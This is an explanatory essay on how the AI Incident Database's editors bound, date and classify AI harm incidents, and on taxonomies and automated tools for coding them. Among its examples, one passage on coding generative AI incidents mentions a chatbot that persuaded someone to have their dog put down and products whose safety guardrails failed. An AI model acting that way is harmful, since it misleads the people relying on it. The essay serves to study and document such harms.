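# Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents: how the AI Incident Database decides what one incident is and what caused it

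## The database, the paper and how the editors studied their own records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of harms and near harms in which AI systems played a part. Human editors maintain it, mostly from news reports. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report that the editors often cannot file an AI harm as a single, dated event with a known cause. Some harms last for years or recur across thousands of users, and sometimes nobody, including the developer, can establish key facts about the system. The paper advises incident databases to record that uncertainty openly and continue cataloguing incidents despite it.

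Paeth and colleagues published the final version in April 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers. They wrote it because the European Union's AI Act obliges companies to report "serious" incidents to national authorities, and several firms were setting up their own AI incident teams. But a law can require reports without specifying whether a fault that hurt 500 people is one incident or 500. Somebody has to decide that for each record, and the AIID's editors had been doing so for years.

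### Where the database came from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), slides by its founder, Sean McGregor, for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The database's blog says it launched publicly in November 2020. It was then a project of the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

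*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argues for building the database on the grounds that AI developers had no shared record of what had gone wrong, so companies kept making the same mistakes. The paper uses aviation as its model. US investigators examine flight data and human error after an accident, and a public database lets anyone search their findings by aircraft, weather or phase of flight. McGregor partly credits this practice for the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970.

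In aviation, investigators provide most of the explanations, but the AIID has no investigators with access to a system's logs. Its editors work from what journalists, courts and companies have already made public.

McGregor took the idea of numbering incidents from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which held 141,076 entries in 2020, gives each publicly disclosed software flaw one identifier, so that a vendor and a government agency can be sure they mean the same flaw. Other groups build severity scores and research on these identifiers. The AIID copied this division of labour. It would number the incidents and collect the documents, and outsiders would add taxonomies, which are fixed sets of questions and categories for coding incidents. McGregor left the incidents untitled at first, partly because companies and nonprofits would have struggled to agree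 on titles.

Editors have since abandoned that restraint and now write a title and a summary for every incident, choose its date, and name the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Unlike a software flaw, which can be located in the code, an AI harm often has no boundary except the one an editor sets. This is why editing became the subject of a research paper.

### From a submission to an incident ID

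The basic unit is the report, a single source document such as a news article, court filing or social media post. Editors set the boundaries of one event or traceable episode and summarise it in a numbered record, called an incident ID, which can include many reports. Incident 3, on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports in 2020. McGregor wanted several reports per incident because people disagree about what happened. In the Boeing case, they disagreed about how much to blame the technology and how much to blame the humans.

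*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors match submitted documents to incidents. Anyone may submit a document, with its address, author, date and full text. An editor then searches the existing incidents by system, place, case name and distinctive phrases. If the document concerns an event already in the database, the editor adds it to that incident's record as another report. This applies even to a lawsuit or an official investigation that follows much later.

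If the event looks new, the editor checks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. An event that passes gets an ID, a cautious title (with "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are in dispute) and a description of about 500 characters. Material without a qualifying event becomes an "issue" or stays out of the database. An editor who cannot tell whether two documents describe the same event is instructed to keep the report and ask for review rather than guess.

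### Incident, near harm and issue

McGregor's slides list the terms rejected in favor of "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not refer to events, and "crash" and "recall" are too narrow. "Incident" covers both a robotaxi collision and a deepfake scam in which the software worked as designed.

The AIID defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. "Alleged" means that the database records public claims of harm without establishing whether each is true. An AI system can be implicated without being the only or main cause.

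In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that only made an accident much more likely, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew put out. The AIID calls both kinds of event incidents, and it calls the milder kind a near harm, meaning an event that would have caused harm if something outside the AI system had not prevented it.

Paeth and colleagues illustrate near harm with Incident 8. In December 2016, on the first day that Uber's self-driving cars carried passengers in San Francisco, a cab driver filmed what appeared to be one of them running a red light. Business Insider's *Video shows a self-driving Uber running a red light* describes the car rolling through the intersection as a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk. Uber blamed the human monitoring the car. Fortune (2017) relayed a *New York Times* report, based on internal documents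 and two anonymous employees, that the mapping software had missed at least six red lights. Nothing in Uber's system stopped the car, so presumably timing and the attention of other people prevented a collision. The AI Incident Database's public page for *Incident 8* nonetheless lists pedestrians and motorists as "harmed", apparently because it uses one field for both the harmed and the nearly harmed.

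The 2026 guide makes the test more precise by requiring that whatever averted the harm be independent of the system. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

An AI issue is an alleged harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". Paeth and colleagues call issues "incidents waiting to happen". *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), a blog post by four of the database's editors, describes a security firm's tests to show how quickly an AI tool could crack passwords. The AIID filed the demonstration as an issue. The same post mentions a British journalist who used an AI copy of his voice to get into his own bank account, which the AIID filed as an incident. The two cases look similar, and an editor applying the 2026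 guide might well file the journalist's test as an issue too, because the guide presumes against treating a security demonstration as an incident unless it led to harm or a credible near harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also tracks AI incidents, has a similar category called a "hazard". Paeth and colleagues planned to align their "issues" with it simply because they expected "hazard", which product safety specialists already use, to become the standard term.

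Changing the label would not be enough to make the AIID's terms match the OECD's, though. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compare the two vocabularies in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. For the OECD, an incident is an event that leads to harm, and a hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A car that runs a red light and hits nobody is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident in the AIID. Two years after the paper, the guide still uses "issue" as the name of the category and explains it partly as "a hazard".

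### How large it is

At the time of the paper, the AIID held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents, and McGregor gave the number of reports as 6,173 that May. By mid-November 2026, the newest record on the AI Incident Database homepage was Incident 1828. ID numbers run higher than the number of incidents because editors retire IDs when they merge duplicates, but the gap seems small. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, puts the numbering at 1470 by the end of April, close to the count of 1,460. The database has roughly doubled since the paper, and probably more than doubled, although the growth partly reflects how much old material the editors work through.

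Mengesha and colleagues tallied 5,866 submissions and found that just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, an average of about 40 each. Most of these people passed on an article they had read about an incident rather than searching systematically.

### How the editors studied their own records

Paeth and colleagues used the AIID and the two taxonomies it has supported longest to study the practical difficulties of reporting, indexing and analysing AI incidents. They picked out incidents that were hard to handle under the editorial rules and sorted the difficulties into four overlapping themes, which they call tentative. The first is time, meaning when the harm began and whether it has ended. The second is multiplicity, where one system fails many people in much the same way. The third is harm to society at large, often without an identifiable victim. The fourth is epistemic uncertainty,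 where facts are unavailable or can never be established.

They then asked whether the taxonomies could handle these cases or had the same problems. The taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) records what harm occurred, and the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records the likely technical cause. Annotators had applied each taxonomy to only about a quarter of the incidents.

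Deliberately picking hard cases can show that a definition has gaps, but not how common such cases are. One well-documented incident that the rules fail to settle is enough to show a gap, and the paper has several. Paeth and colleagues do not say how many of the 750 incidents they found ambiguous, or how they chose their examples. If one record in fifty has unclear boundaries, a researcher can set those records aside, but if it is one in three, any total drawn from the database depends heavily on the editors' rules.

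The paper reports no statistic for agreement between editors. The usual check is to give two editors the same documents, keep them from conferring, and measure how often they draw the same incident boundary or choose the same code. Paeth and colleagues say that people coding with the CSET taxonomy differed, and that better definitions and examples narrowed the differences without removing them, but they give no figures. They also don't test their remedies, for instance by checking whether labels for uncertain facts lead later users to better conclusions.

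The authors were also assessing their own work. McGregor heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, Frase sits on its board, and Atherton edits the database. Paeth, Pittaras and McGregor were at UL Research Institutes, which had announced a partnership with the Collaborative in February 2024. The authors call the two taxonomies "independent" in the abstract, but Frase co-wrote the report that set out the CSET taxonomy, and Pittaras and McGregor wrote the paper that set out the other.

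The fact that the editors studied their own records is not much of a problem for the list of difficulties. People who run a database gain little by publicising its faults, and few others have handled enough cases to know them. The remedies deserve more suspicion, because the editors devised several of them and report no outside assessment.

The editors had already described these difficulties in the 2023 blog post. Khoa Lam called deciding whether something is an incident the most important challenge of the job. Atherton named chronology, and working out who had deployed a system and whom it had harmed. Janet Schwartz named reports that turn out to be one piece of a bigger story. The post is weak corroboration, since Atherton co-wrote both texts and the other three editors helped with the paper, but it suggests that the themes came from daily work rather than from a search for something to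 publish.

Atherton and McGregor, two of the paper's five authors, later described the editors' practice in Version 2 of the AIID's public editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026. It expands the earlier version with a step-by-step workflow, an order of preference for dating incidents and rules for campaigns that contain many smaller events. Atherton and McGregor used generative AI tools to help with the research and drafting, and they say they reviewed the result and take responsibility for it. The guide's rules are defaults. An editor may depart from one where following it strictly would make a record less accurate, less legible or less fair to the evidence, and should leave a short note if the departure affects something consequential, such as the incident's date or boundary. Atherton and McGregor do not say how often editors depart from the defaults, or how closely two editors applying the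 same one would agree.

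## Deciding where one incident ends and another begins

### Dating a harm that lasted years

The AIID dates the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to 1 September 2018, about five years after the harm began. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes accusations against parents who had made minor, honest mistakes, such as a missing signature on a contract. Some families lost children to foster care, and the government resigned in January 2021.

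Paeth and colleagues use this case, Incident 101, as their main example of "temporal ambiguity". The incident has no clear start because no one is sure when the tax authority began using the faulty algorithmic components in its decisions. It has no clear end either, because a family can stay in debt or apart long after the accusations stop. In October 2021, nine months after the government fell, Amnesty International still called the scandal "ongoing".

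The news articles attached to *Incident 101* in the AI Incident Database contain several possible dates for the incident. Vice reported that the authority had wrongly accused 26,000 families since 2013. Politico reported that Chermaine Leysner received a demand in 2012 to repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The record gives the date as 2018, the year the scandal became public.

Atherton and McGregor now give editors an order of preference for dates in the Version 2 guide:

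1. the date of the harmful event
2. in an ongoing episode, the date harm first occurred, such as the earliest documented discriminatory decision
3. in a bounded series, the earliest identifiable event
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if the underlying date cannot be established
5. the first public report of harm
6. as a last resort, the publication date of the article used to open the record

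Under the second rule, the date of the Dutch scandal would move to 2013, or to 2012 if an editor could show that the algorithm played a part in Leysner's letter. But the date may well stay at 2018 for some time, because the guide applies to new and actively revised records, and Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of old ones to be a separate project. Until that clean-up happens, a researcher who sorts incidents by date will mix dates of harm with dates of publicity.

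The order of preference doesn't determine when an incident ends. The submission form has a field for the incident date but none for an end date, so a crash that lasted seconds and a scandal that lasted years each get a single date. Editors can describe later developments in a free-text note, but the guide makes these notes optional, and they are much harder to search or count than dates.

The scandal could be counted as one incident or as 26,000. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between one "umbrella" event and a separate incident for each family, but do not resolve it. Version 2 strongly favours the umbrella. Editors should open a smaller record inside a larger episode only if someone has documented the smaller event independently and people would want to find it separately. Leysner's case might pass that test. Most of the other families' cases would not, because no journalist wrote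 about them individually.

An umbrella record can also include reports that don't belong in it. Two of the six articles attached to Incident 101 are *Wired* pieces from 2023 about the city of Rotterdam, which used a different algorithm to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The consulting firm Accenture built that system, and the city took over its development in 2018. Both cases involve a Dutch public body suspecting benefit claimants of fraud, but the deployer, the software and the benefit are all different. Under the guide's rule that reports share a record only when they describe the same underlying event, the Rotterdam case should probably have its own.

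### Campaigns and the events inside them

The boundaries of a disinformation campaign are harder to set than those of the Dutch scandal because the people running it keep changing what they do, and journalists often write about the whole effort at once. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 602* covers Russian use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and the editors' note calls the record a "catch-all" for journalism that describes Russian AI disinformation in "more overarching than discrete ways". News stories tend to merge many small events, such as bots generating posts, into one transnational narrative and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

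The catch-all is dated 2 October 2023, yet three of its seven reports are from 2022. Another has the headline "AI Helps Uncover Russian State-Sponsored Disinformation in Hungary", which credits AI with helping the researchers who exposed the campaign.

Editors kept a similar campaign, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 585*, out of the catch-all. It concerns Moscow-based companies that allegedly paired local writers in Latin America with AI chatbots, which spread the stories on social media. The note on Incident 602 justifies the separate record by its "distinct and interesting nature". Another editor could hardly apply "interesting" as a test. A better reason is that the record names the companies, several individuals and the target region. Its date is still awkward. The record gives 26 October 2023, but one of its own reports discusses an article placed that August, and the US State Department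 described the campaign as "on-going" in November.

A single deepfake is much easier to handle. In July 2024 a fabricated video suggested that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a Bugatti during a visit to Paris. The AI Incident Database lists this as *Incident 755*, and the video, victim and false claim are all identifiable. The date is still open to argument, but by only two days rather than five years. The database gives 3 July, while one of the attached reports says the story appeared on a French-language website on 1 July.

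The video was also part of a larger campaign, and editors link its record to one with 36 reports about John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who reportedly ran a network of fake news sites. Atherton and McGregor turn this into a rule that a campaign and one of its events may both have records if the campaign is a bounded episode and the event has its own date, victim, place, mechanism, consequence or official response. One news article can support both records, and editors should link them as "related incidents". They should not open a record for every post or image.

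This rule is reasonable for looking things up, since a reader interested in Zelenska and a reader interested in Dougan's network can each find what they want. But the same harm can be counted twice in any total. The rule also depends on the word "bounded". A campaign counts as bounded when a source presents it as one operation with common actors, tools, targets and aims, so a journalist's framing can still decide whether it qualifies. Incident 585 seems to meet that standard. Incident 602 probably does not, and an editor starting afresh under Version 2 would have good reason to split it or file much of it as issues.

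### The same failure, many times over

The editors handle repeated failures as variants. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) defined a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Their example was face-recognition systems that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints.

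The AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems and had accepted none of them as an incident, because no report identified a Palestinian whom the software had mistaken for someone else. An editor could have treated the surveillance itself as a violation of the rights to privacy and equal treatment, but McGregor and colleagues noted that some Palestinians might say human guards would impose the same harms without the software, in which case the AI would have made no difference. The AIID filed the reports as issues, which kept them in the database without deciding whether the AI had made a difference.

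They then supposed that the authorities disclosed every misidentification. An editor who wrote a full record for each would soon fall behind. Instead, the first misidentification would become an incident and each later one would become a variant of it, since the system, its purpose, the technical failing, the harm and the harmed population would be the same. To let people cite a particular case, McGregor and colleagues proposed identifiers of the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, where the namespace identifies the body that issued the number. If the first misidentification were Incident 900, its fourth variant would be AIID:900.4. A national database could use its country code as the namespace, so its numbers wouldn't clash with those of other databases. A plain number would still refer to the original incident, so old citations would keep working.

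In a December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues wrote that, besides saving labour, variants would build up large sets of inputs that had led AI systems to cause harm, which developers could use as safety tests. They expected generative AI to make the curve of incidents go "vertical" and said they would soon begin collecting harmful generated text. For this reason, a variant doesn't need a published report outside the AIID, unlike an ordinary incident.

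That lower standard of evidence makes variants easy to add but also easy to get wrong, because someone still has to establish that two failures had the same cause. Atherton and McGregor have become more cautious about this. An editor who doesn't know which system was involved in one of the events, or who sees a substantially different mechanism, should normally use the looser "related incident" link. Editors may also give a repeated failure its own full record if adding it to an old one would hide a distinct actor, place or institutional response. Because of these exceptions, two careful editors could easily file the same event differently. The Dutch scandal has no variants listed, although thousands of families received much the same treatment from the same system.

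Editors need enough detail about repeated failures to tell them apart, as two incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software show. Incident 434 is a multi-car pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla allegedly in self-driving mode braked suddenly. In Incident 145, a Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. (Paeth and colleagues describe it as a misread stop sign, but the record's title refers to the moon.) The reports are detailed enough to distinguish an unexpected stop in a tunnel from a vision error, so two records make sense.

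The AI Incident Database's *Incident 711* has no such detail. It covers an investigation by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, into whether Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million vehicles had fixed Autopilot's safety problems. The regulator tied the software to hundreds of crashes. The *Guardian* counted at least 13 fatal crashes and the *Wall Street Journal* at least 14 deaths. Both counts may be right if one crash killed two people. The record lists none of the crashes separately, and it uses the date of the investigation, 26 April 2024.

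Version 2 normally treats an investigation as a later stage of an existing incident. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, the notice of the investigation goes into the record of the obstruction. By that rule, Incident 711 should not be a separate incident. Its two articles could go into an older AIID record, "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes", which is dated June 2016 and has 22 reports. The guide does not discuss Incident 711, so this is an inference from its rules.

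The robotaxi example is easier than the Tesla case, however, because it has one investigation and one event. The Tesla investigation covers many crashes. Some may have their own records, and the press may never have described others individually. According to the guide, a recall notice can reveal incidents nobody had documented before, and an investigation could presumably do the same. An editor might therefore defend a new record for the newly revealed crashes, though it should carry the date of the first crash if anyone can establish it. Moving the articles into the 2016 collection would remove a record that presents a regulatory action as an accident, but it would not help readers tell one fatal crash from another, which would require crash-by-crash data from Tesla or the regulator.

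### Harm that shows up only in the aggregate

People were harmed in the Tesla and Dutch cases, even if editors can't list them all, but with recommendation algorithms it may be impossible to identify anyone who was harmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348* says that YouTube's algorithm allegedly pushed videos about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election disproportionately to the users who most doubted the result.

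In the research behind it, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied 361 YouTube users in November and December 2020. They used a convenience sample, meaning people they could readily recruit, so the results may not hold for YouTube users in general. Participants rated their concern about election fraud from zero to 100, then followed a series of recommended videos while the researchers recorded what the algorithm recommended. Sceptics received an average of 12 recommendations for videos about election fraud and other participants received 4, according to CSMaP's *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, an announcement from the New York University centre behind the study.

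People were clearly shown different videos, but there is little evidence that this harmed anyone. The videos included some that rejected the fraud claims and some that were neutral. Bisbee told the student newspaper Washington Square News (*YouTube recommends more election fraud videos to skeptics, NYU study finds*, 2022) that he did not think the recommendations had radicalised people, though he did see evidence that the algorithm had an influence of its own. The AIID's page for *YouTube users skeptical of US election results* nevertheless lists Incident 348 as a case in which they were harmed.

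Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any individual was directly harmed, but they see a considerable danger to society if polarised political discourse counts as a harm in itself. In 2024 their policy was to index such cases as incidents, though they warned that these are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare.

Version 2 is narrower. If a source presents only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file it as an issue until someone can identify the underlying incidents. Incident 348 looks like an issue under that rule, but this is my inference, and the AIID still lists it as an incident. An editor could disagree, because the guide counts harm to a social system and the researchers recorded actual recommendations to actual people. But the guide also calls for a documented adverse consequence,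 and a longer list of videos, some of them debunking the fraud claims, is a weak candidate.

The narrower rule makes an incident record a more reliable sign that somebody was harmed. It also stops each new study of the same platform from becoming another "incident". People can still find those studies by searching issues alongside incidents.

A harm that only statistics can reveal may never become an incident in the AIID, because it stays an issue "until the underlying incidents can be resolved". A parent falsely accused of fraud knows about the accusation, but a YouTube user who sees 12 videos can't know that someone with different opinions would have seen 4, so no individual complaint will arrive. The "issue" category also fits such harms badly, because the AIID defines an issue as a harm that has "yet to occur or be detected", and a good statistical study may have detected one.

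Version 2 relaxes this rule for decisions about jobs, credit, schooling and public services. The victim of an incident can be an identifiable cohort subjected to a consequential ranking or denial, or the people affected by a bounded deployment with traceable decisions. A biased hiring tool at a named company could therefore qualify without a named applicant. Leaving out the YouTube study seems right to me only because its evidence of harm is weak. The same rule would also exclude a rigorous experiment showing that a recommendation system had made thousands of people ill, if it didn't show which ones, and that would be a serious omission.

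### Handing part of the job to software

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could find the right incident for a new report. They used an October 2024 snapshot of the AIID with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, leaving out issues. A language model converted the title and text of each report, and the title and description of each incident, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software then ranked all the incidents by how closely their numbers matched the report's.

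They trained the models on three quarters of the data, used an eighth for tuning and tested on the remaining 475 reports. The best model put the correct incident among its first three suggestions 98.2% of the time. A standard method based on shared words scored 58.4%, and the best model using only titles scored 77.2%. In a separate test with growing amounts of training data, the model's score rose from 92.1% to 95.3% but dipped to 88.3% along the way, so the improvement was less steady than the paper suggests.

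The "correct" incident for each report was the one the AIID's editors had chosen. For many reports, nobody would dispute their choice. When a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were sent to hospital, but both clearly described the same accident. Software that finds such matches could save editors a lot of searching.

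But a high score can't show that the editors drew the boundaries well. If the Rotterdam articles were among the test reports, a model would have been marked correct only if it filed them under the childcare scandal. The test was also easier than the real job because every report belonged to an existing incident, so the software never had to recognise a new event. And the editors had written the incident descriptions after reading reports on the same events, perhaps including the test reports themselves. Russo and colleagues leave testing the system in live editing to future work.

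Grouping reports is harder for software when it must also decide how many incidents there are. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped news reports about AI harms from several large collections. At first they let matches chain together, so that if report A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This produced a single "incident" of more than 260,000 reports. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which sorted about 265,000 reports of specific events into 54,386 incidents. On test data from the AIID and AIAAIC, another public incident repository, the stricter method made 476 groups where human editors had made 351 incidents.

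Some of those extra groups are surely mistakes, with one accident split in two because the articles used different words. Others might be separate events that an editor had put under one heading. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases because it also uses the editors' choices as the correct answer. To find out, someone would have to reread the articles and decide where each incident begins and ends before looking at the record.

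## Deciding what caused the harm and how to classify it

### Missing facts

After deciding which event a record covers, an editor still has to work out what caused the harm, but news articles seldom identify the exact model, how the company had configured it or how many people it hurt. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are "unavailable" to editors from facts that are "unattainable" for everyone. A company may know which version of its chatbot was live on a given day but not tell the public, which makes that fact unavailable. If the company never logged a conversation, or someone destroyed the logs, the exact words may be unattainable.

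Developers can also not know how their own products are set up, because customers adapt them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model. Richards and colleagues treat this reply as blame-shifting, and it may well be, but the developer may also not have known how each hospital had set up the model.

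Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would reduce the gaps but not close them. Frase and Dixon write in *AI Incident Collection* that mandatory reports could include an analysis of root causes, which reports from journalists and other outsiders rarely contain. The drawbacks they list include too many low-value reports if the criteria are too broad. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reporting requirements in force in May 2026 were still narrow. Even a broad requirement couldn't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. One lost log doesn't show how large the remaining gap would be, but a law that also made companies keep logs would shrink it.

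In 2023, the AIID's editors began tagging companies' responses to incidents, hoping these voluntary disclosures would include technical detail. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with that tag and found five official statements from a developer or deployer. None had enough detail to help another company avoid the same failure.

Paeth and colleagues say that causation can be impossible to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. Strictly speaking, they are right, but the answer is often obvious. In Incident 72, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Nobody can know for certain what would have happened with a correct translation, but the police would have had no apparent reason to arrest him.

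### Would it have happened anyway?

Atherton and McGregor turn this reasoning into a but-for test. Editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If not, the system is "implicated", which doesn't mean that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. The Facebook case passes the test even though the police also made a bad decision.

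The word "omission" in the test affects whether an editor attributes a harm to an AI system. Suppose an AI weapons scanner misses a knife that a human guard would also have missed, and someone is stabbed. The stabbing would still have happened without the scanner, but not if the scanner had worked properly. The test's full wording suggests that editors should imagine the scanner working, but the guide's one-page summary mentions only the harm "without the AI system", which suggests imagining the scanner absent. CSET's annotators consider how the system could have behaved, linking a technology to a harm if its behaviour clearly contributed and the harm might not have occurred had it acted differently.

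A harder problem arises when two causes are each enough on their own. For example, a benefits officer who is prejudiced against foreign applicants might use software with the same bias. The software recommends rejecting an applicant, and the officer does. The officer would have rejected the applicant without the software, so the software fails the test. But an unprejudiced officer who followed the software would also have rejected the applicant, so the officer's prejudice fails it too. By this reasoning neither bias caused the rejection, which is absurd.

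Courts face the same problem when two separate fires merge and burn down a house. Some American courts ask instead whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the damage. The AIID's editors could do something similar, because Atherton and McGregor define an implicated system as one that played an important role in the chain of events, and call the but-for question only "usually sufficient". But their 60-second checklist requires that the AI "passes the but-for test", so an editor working from it would probably leave out the benefits case.

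The but-for test would skew the database because it works worst where an institution already treated people badly before it bought the software. An example is the argument that human guards at Israeli checkpoints would do the same harm without face recognition. Editors would do better to accept such a case when there is evidence that the software's output was used in the decision, and to describe the human's part in the record.

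### Coding the harm

The CSET taxonomy treats harm and cause as separate questions. Its annotators had coded 214 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper. CSET reports a total of nearly 300 for June 2022 to June 2024 and has since discontinued the work.

Tangible harm means an injury, loss or damage that someone could observe. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on a society's norms. The Dutch families suffered tangible harm when they lost money, and intangible harm when the tax authority treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud.

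Annotators judge tangible harm in steps, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page sets out. They first record whether any tangible harm occurred, ignoring the AI. They then record whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour can be clearly linked to the outcome, and whether someone could in theory identify a specific victim. They can answer "maybe" to many of the questions. They choose a harm level only after these steps, so two people who choose different levels can see whether they disagree about the harm or about the AI.

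Some definitions leave no room for judgement. For example, a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. Others require restraint, such as the instruction to record discrimination only on clear evidence and never "based on expectation alone".

CSET's annotators disagreed less after repeated revisions, partly because the revisions added questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, which directed the annotators to the same details. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining differences partly to the annotators' cultural and personal experience. Intangible harm was especially difficult because annotators often couldn't tell whether it had occurred or was only possible.

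It is unclear how much the revisions helped, because neither the paper nor the database's page on the taxonomy gives a figure for agreement between annotators. CSET published its annotation guide on GitHub and had the data to measure agreement, since two annotators coded every incident independently before peer review. The name of the taxonomy page suggests that the database stores each annotator's codes separately. If so, an outsider could compare them, although peer review may already have removed some of the disagreements.

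### Coding the technical cause

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the GMF taxonomy on the "good morning" arrest in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 incidents by the time of the paper.

The annotator first codes the system's goal as "Translation", citing a passage that describes Facebook's translation of the post. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and finds two, one about gender bias in Google Translate and one about a Chinese app that produced a racial slur.

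The annotator next classifies the method. One article mentions that Facebook had announced a switch to neural machine translation that August, which supports the label "Neural Network". The annotator adds "Distributional Learning" (roughly, learning what words mean from the words around them) from general knowledge of translation systems.

The technical cause takes the most guesswork. An article explains that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for software to translate. That explanation, combined with what experts know about languages with few training examples, leads to the labels "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".

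The annotator links each code to the passages that support it, writes a comment explaining the choice and labels the code "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (likely but less certain). By those definitions, "Translation" should be known, but "Limited Training Data" should be only potential because the quoted passages describe the difficulty of Arabic in general, not the data Facebook used.

Pittaras and McGregor first tried the method on 41 incidents, with annotators who had PhD-level expertise. About 49% of the codes were known and 51% potential. The 49% overstates how often the methods and failure causes were known, because the goal is nearly always known. The annotators assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes per incident. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the method and cause codes were.

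The labels let researchers exclude guesses and let later editors upgrade them when new evidence appears. This is the paper's best way to handle uncertainty, but errors can still spread because annotators consult the codes of similar past incidents when they choose new ones. If an early annotator wrongly blames training data for a translation error, the next annotator sees that code and becomes more likely to repeat it, and after ten incidents the guess would look like a pattern. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels that other people had chosen, which may improve the codes but makes agreement between annotators much less informative.

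Coding is also harder when systems change over time. If Facebook's mistranslation had happened a year earlier, "Neural Network" might have been the wrong code, even though the product and its goal were the same. An incident that lasts for years may involve several models, each with different safeguards and faults. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to assume that a product named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

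### When nothing malfunctioned

Deepfakes fit the GMF taxonomy badly because the software often does what its user wants. An annotator can code the goal of a fake election video and perhaps the method, but there may be no technical failure to code, and choosing one anyway would invent a defect. Paeth and colleagues reply that nobody has to apply the taxonomy to such incidents, which is reasonable but leaves out a lot of the database. In an earlier edition of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to code the AIID's incidents, 51% had the label "intentional". Malicious actors accounted for 57% of the risks reported in 2025.

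In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) used a broad definition of failure to code 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Each incident could have several "sociotechnical failure modes", including hallucination, malicious use and failed safety guardrails, so a coder could record both that a person set out to do harm and that the product should have refused to help. Most of the incidents came from how people used the systems, and most harmed someone other than the user.

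When an article didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered significantly. CSET's annotators, by contrast, could answer "maybe". In the current edition of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the lowest severity level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type. The three projects could therefore classify the same article as serious harm, unclear harm or almost none, and differences between their totals would partly reflect these rules.

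### How well people and language models agree

CSET no longer codes incidents, but language models now apply a version of its harm categories to the whole database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version of this language-model system. A Claude model first summarised each incident and classified its risks. In a separate step, it rated the severity of the harm using only a structured list of reported harms, because commentary in news articles had distorted its ratings. It also wrote a short reason for each decision.

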